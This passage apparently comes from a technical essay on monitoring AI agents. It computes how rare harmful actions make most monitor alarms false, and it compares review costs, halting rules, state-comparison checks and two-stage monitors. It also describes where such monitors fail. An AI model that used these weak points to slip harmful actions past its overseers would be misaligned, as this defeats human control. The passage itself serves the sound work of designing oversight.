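- 99,900 are harmless, and the monitor flags 1,998 of them.

Only 90 of the 2,088 alarms are real, or about 4%. The monitor is informative, since a flagged action is 43 times as likely to be harmful as the average action, but harmful actions are so rare that false alarms far outnumber real ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only about 0.09% of harmless actions.

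If reviewing each alarm takes €5 worth of a person's time, each harmful action caught costs €116. That is worth paying to prevent the loss of a customer database, but not to prevent a needless comment on a support ticket. Reviewers may also become careless when about 22 of every 23 alarms are false. If the agent instead halts at every alarm, it has an 87% chance of halting during a task with 100 harmless steps.

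Ordinary planning can handle the decision about what to do after an alarm well. If there is a 4% chance of losing €10,000, it makes sense for the agent to pause and ask, but if the possible loss is only €10, it might as well continue and leave the matter for a later check. Deciding by expected cost is safe only if the agent gives the alarm enough weight, so an owner may still want certain alarms to stop the agent automatically.

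Comparing states can produce far fewer false alarms than guessing which actions look suspicious. On the 206 business tasks, EffectMatch accepted all 618 correct results, while a rule of cancelling after any tool error rejected 21 of them in which the agent had recovered from an error. But this accuracy depends on a good list of permitted changes. Agent-Diff had to exclude harmless differences, such as a record's last-updated time, by hand for every task. It also ran each agent in its own copy of the services, so nobody else could change anything. In services that people share, a simple comparison would also flag other people's changes.

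Checking only state-changing actions would also help. If these are a fifth of all actions and include all the harmful ones, the same monitor raises 398 false alarms instead of 1,998, and about 18% of its alarms are real.

A second monitor can further raise the share of alarms that are real by examining only what the first one flagged. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent, it confirms 81 of the 90 real alarms and about 40 of the 1,998 false ones, so two thirds of the remaining alarms are real. If both monitors work from the same list of permitted changes, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second will add little.
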